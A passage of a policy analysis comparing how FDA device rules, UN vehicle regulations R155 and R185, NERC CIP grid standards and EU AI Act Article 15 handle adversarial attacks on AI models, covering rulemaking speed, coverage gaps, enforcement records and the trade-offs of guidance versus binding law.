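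*FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the 2026 version appeared two days after the FDA's new quality regulation took effect. The FDA could move so quickly because it used a procedure for minor policy changes and technical clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

A new list of attacks for manufacturers to consider is not a minor change. The FDA put its list in the separate draft guidance on AI devices, which is still unfinished after 23 months. If the FDA finishes it at the end of the current fiscal year, in September 2027, it will have taken 32 months. The agency's fastest revisions have therefore done little to address attacks on models.

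UN regulations change more slowly. R155 has had three supplements since 2021, none of them about AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they cover transition rules for older vehicle types, examples of spoofing, and an extension to all vehicles in the category that includes motorcycles.

The formal steps take about a year. R185 passed the UN working party in January 2026 and the forum in June, and the period for objections ends in January 2027. If the working party approved an Annex 5 entry on altered road signs in January 2027, the entry could bind carmakers by early 2028 on the same timetable.

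That would be before Article 15 applies to medical devices, but the UN's cybersecurity group doesn't seem close to proposing such an entry. In its September 2026 minutes, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the group only invites members to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5". Its draft terms of reference, which run until November 2029, include vehicles built in several stages and software version numbering but don't mention AI.

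Reaching agreement takes much longer than the formal steps. The group that drafted R185 started work in 2019, according to Inside Global Tech, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Canada's representative traced the effort back a decade. If the group takes until its January 2029 deadline to finish the next amendments and the later steps again take a year, the last amendments would become binding around January 2030.

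The CIP standards are the slowest example. In March 2026, FERC approved changes to accommodate virtualisation, which lets one physical machine do the work of several computers. Going by NERC's project number, 2016-02, the work began in 2016. Alrich (2017), in *What about Virtualization?*, pointed out that the standards did not cover virtual machines, although many companies with high- and medium-impact systems already used them. Control rooms are now in much the same position with AI.

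Alrich predicted that the drafting team would never finish this part of its work. In November 2018, the team was still explaining its plans to the industry (NERC, *Project 2016-02 Modifications to CIP Standards*, 2018). In early 2022, it released a third draft for 45 days of comment and voting (NERC, *CIP Virtualization Draft 3 Industry Webinar Slides*, 2022).

NERC sent the finished standards to FERC in July 2024 and corrected some errors in May 2025. FERC proposed to approve them in September 2025 and approved them on 19 March 2026 (FERC, 2026). Under NERC's timetable, companies must comply from 1 July 2028 but can start earlier. The process will have taken about 12 years, including eight before FERC received the standards.

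A rule on AI tools needn't take as long as the virtualisation project, which changed 11 standards and added or revised 22 definitions. FERC can also set a deadline. In January 2023 it ordered NERC to write a standard on monitoring inside protected networks, and in June 2025 it approved the first version of that standard, CIP-015. NERC's roadmap doesn't recommend a standard on AI, so an order from FERC may be the quickest way to get one.

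Legislatures can also act quickly. The EU proposed and adopted the Digital Omnibus in about eight months, but the Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI.

### What each route misses

| Route | Products and companies it misses | Where it applies | Attacks it misses or may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US device law | Software that isn't legally a device; under section 524B, devices that can't connect | United States | Most privacy attacks; perhaps physical evasion |
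| R155 | Companies that operate automated vehicles; suppliers, except through the carmaker | Countries that apply the regulation | Probably stickers on signs; perhaps poisoning during development |
| R185 | Cars with only driver assistance | From 2027, countries that apply it | Attacks that don't affect driving, such as copying a model |
| CIP standards | Local distribution; most advisory tools; product makers | United States and much of Canada | False data from a permitted source |
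| Article 15 | Cars; the lowest-risk medical devices; grid tools that only improve efficiency | European Union | Few on paper; perhaps attacks by authorised users |

Article 15 covers the most types of attack and more than one sector, but not cars. It will also exempt many products already on sale until their makers significantly change the design. Sector rules have similar gaps. Section 524B applies to submissions made since March 2023, so the FDA hasn't reviewed older devices under it unless their makers have resubmitted them.

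R155 is more lenient with vehicle types first approved before July 2024 (July 2029 for motorcycles and similar vehicles), even when an authority later extends the approval. If the manufacturer couldn't develop such a vehicle under its certified security process, it only has to show that it considered security adequately during development. It can also use a different protection where a listed one isn't technically feasible.

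In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what happens if a manufacturer closes and can't meet its duties for cars still on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In that case, there may be nobody to retrain a vulnerable model.

Some medical tools fall outside every route. Since 2016, US law has excluded certain software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools and some programs that advise doctors without analysing images. A general chatbot usually falls outside the definition too if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis, even if doctors use it that way. The models that overlooked cancers in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment were general-purpose models of this kind. Article 15 may not apply either, because whether an AI system is high-risk also depends largely on its intended purpose.

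The AI Act has a clearer advantage when a manufacturer builds a general-purpose model into a regulated product. Device and vehicle rules hold the manufacturer responsible, even though it may know little about how another company trained the model. The AI Act places duties on both companies. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to do adversarial testing, though its aim is to find large-scale risks, not to protect a particular tumour detector. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25 will also require the model's supplier to agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information and technical access it needs to comply.

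The CIP standards cover low-impact grid systems but require little of them. FERC estimates that the revised rules for these systems will affect 1,673 US companies and other organisations. It counts 406 of them as small and expects each of those to spend about $34,000 in total on setting up the controls and three years of paperwork. The rules don't require model testing, and that budget wouldn't leave much money for it.

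The UN route covers the most countries but leaves out the two largest car markets, the United States and China, unless they choose to adopt GTR 26. China's representative told the UN working party that it was preparing national rules based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Chinese rules could therefore be stricter than the UN's, though the minutes contain nothing about attacks on models.

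### Enforcement so far

The last column of the first table is empty for every rule. R185 and Article 15 don't apply yet, so nobody can have broken them. For the other three, the available accounts describe questions and audits but no penalty for a model that an attacker could fool. These include Hogan Lovells and Henry on FDA reviews, and FERC's 2026 report on CIP audits. NERC's $10 million penalty in 2019 can't have been for a model's poor robustness, because no CIP requirement covers model robustness.

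There may still have been cases that the public can't see. The FDA's public database of 510(k) decisions lists the devices it cleared but not those it refused. A company can also fix a problem, or withdraw its submission, before the FDA decides. Under R155, an authority that refuses a vehicle must notify the other countries on a standard form, which has a space for remarks but no field for the reason. Since 2020, US regulators have kept filings on CIP violations confidential.

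Ordinary security flaws have led to recalls. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles a few days after the public learned that two researchers had taken control of a Jeep over the internet. In August 2017, the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers that needed a security update. Both recalls came before section 524B and R155, so regulators didn't need a dedicated cybersecurity rule to act.

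Regulators have also acted on how driving software behaves when no attack is involved. In February 2023, Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars because their driver assistance could, among other things, let them enter a junction without fully stopping at a stop sign. The first penalty for a model's vulnerability to attack could therefore come under general safety law, particularly if a researcher shows that the attack works on a product in everyday use.

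### Whether guidance gives up too much for speed

Guidance can leave companies unsure what to do. A company can't tell from the FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance how much adversarial testing will satisfy a reviewer. Guidance can also change while a company is developing a device, which might take years. The FDA replaced its 2025 guidance after seven months.

Binding law hasn't been much more predictable. The EU set a date for Article 15 to apply to medical devices, moved it back a year, and may now remove the direct duty. Companies are still waiting for the final cybersecurity standard.

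Guidance can also give the public less say. Al-Faruque reports that in February 2026 the FDA published the final text and took comments afterwards. But the FDA used this faster procedure for minor changes, and it put the AI draft out for comment first, so the public lost little say about attacks on models.

More formal procedures don't always attract a wide public either. FERC received seven sets of comments on the virtualisation proposal, from utilities, grid organisations, an industry association and the equipment maker GE Vernova. GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud systems, but FERC declined because they were outside the proceeding's scope. For automated driving, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) opened a 30-day comment period on 23 January, the last day of the session at which the UN working party sent the text forward for a vote. Americans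 could still influence their government's position before the June vote, but the main drafting was over.

The slower process did improve the CIP standards. NERC wanted to let companies exempt themselves from certain requirements that their systems couldn't meet, such as when a "black box" device has few settings. The company would choose an alternative protection, and regulators might not find out until an audit. FERC kept the exemption but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make companies report each use, and send FERC an annual summary that doesn't name companies. These rules could matter for AI if a utility argues that a supplier's model can't meet a requirement.

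Public debate matters most when a rule involves a choice between competing interests, such as how much accuracy on ordinary scans patients should give up for protection against a rare attack. The FDA's draft lets the manufacturer and the reviewer make that choice without patients. A list of known attacks needs expert knowledge and frequent updates, so it fits better in guidance, which the FDA can revise quickly. The FDA could use its power under section 524B to set the main duty in a regulation, after public comment, and keep the list in guidance.
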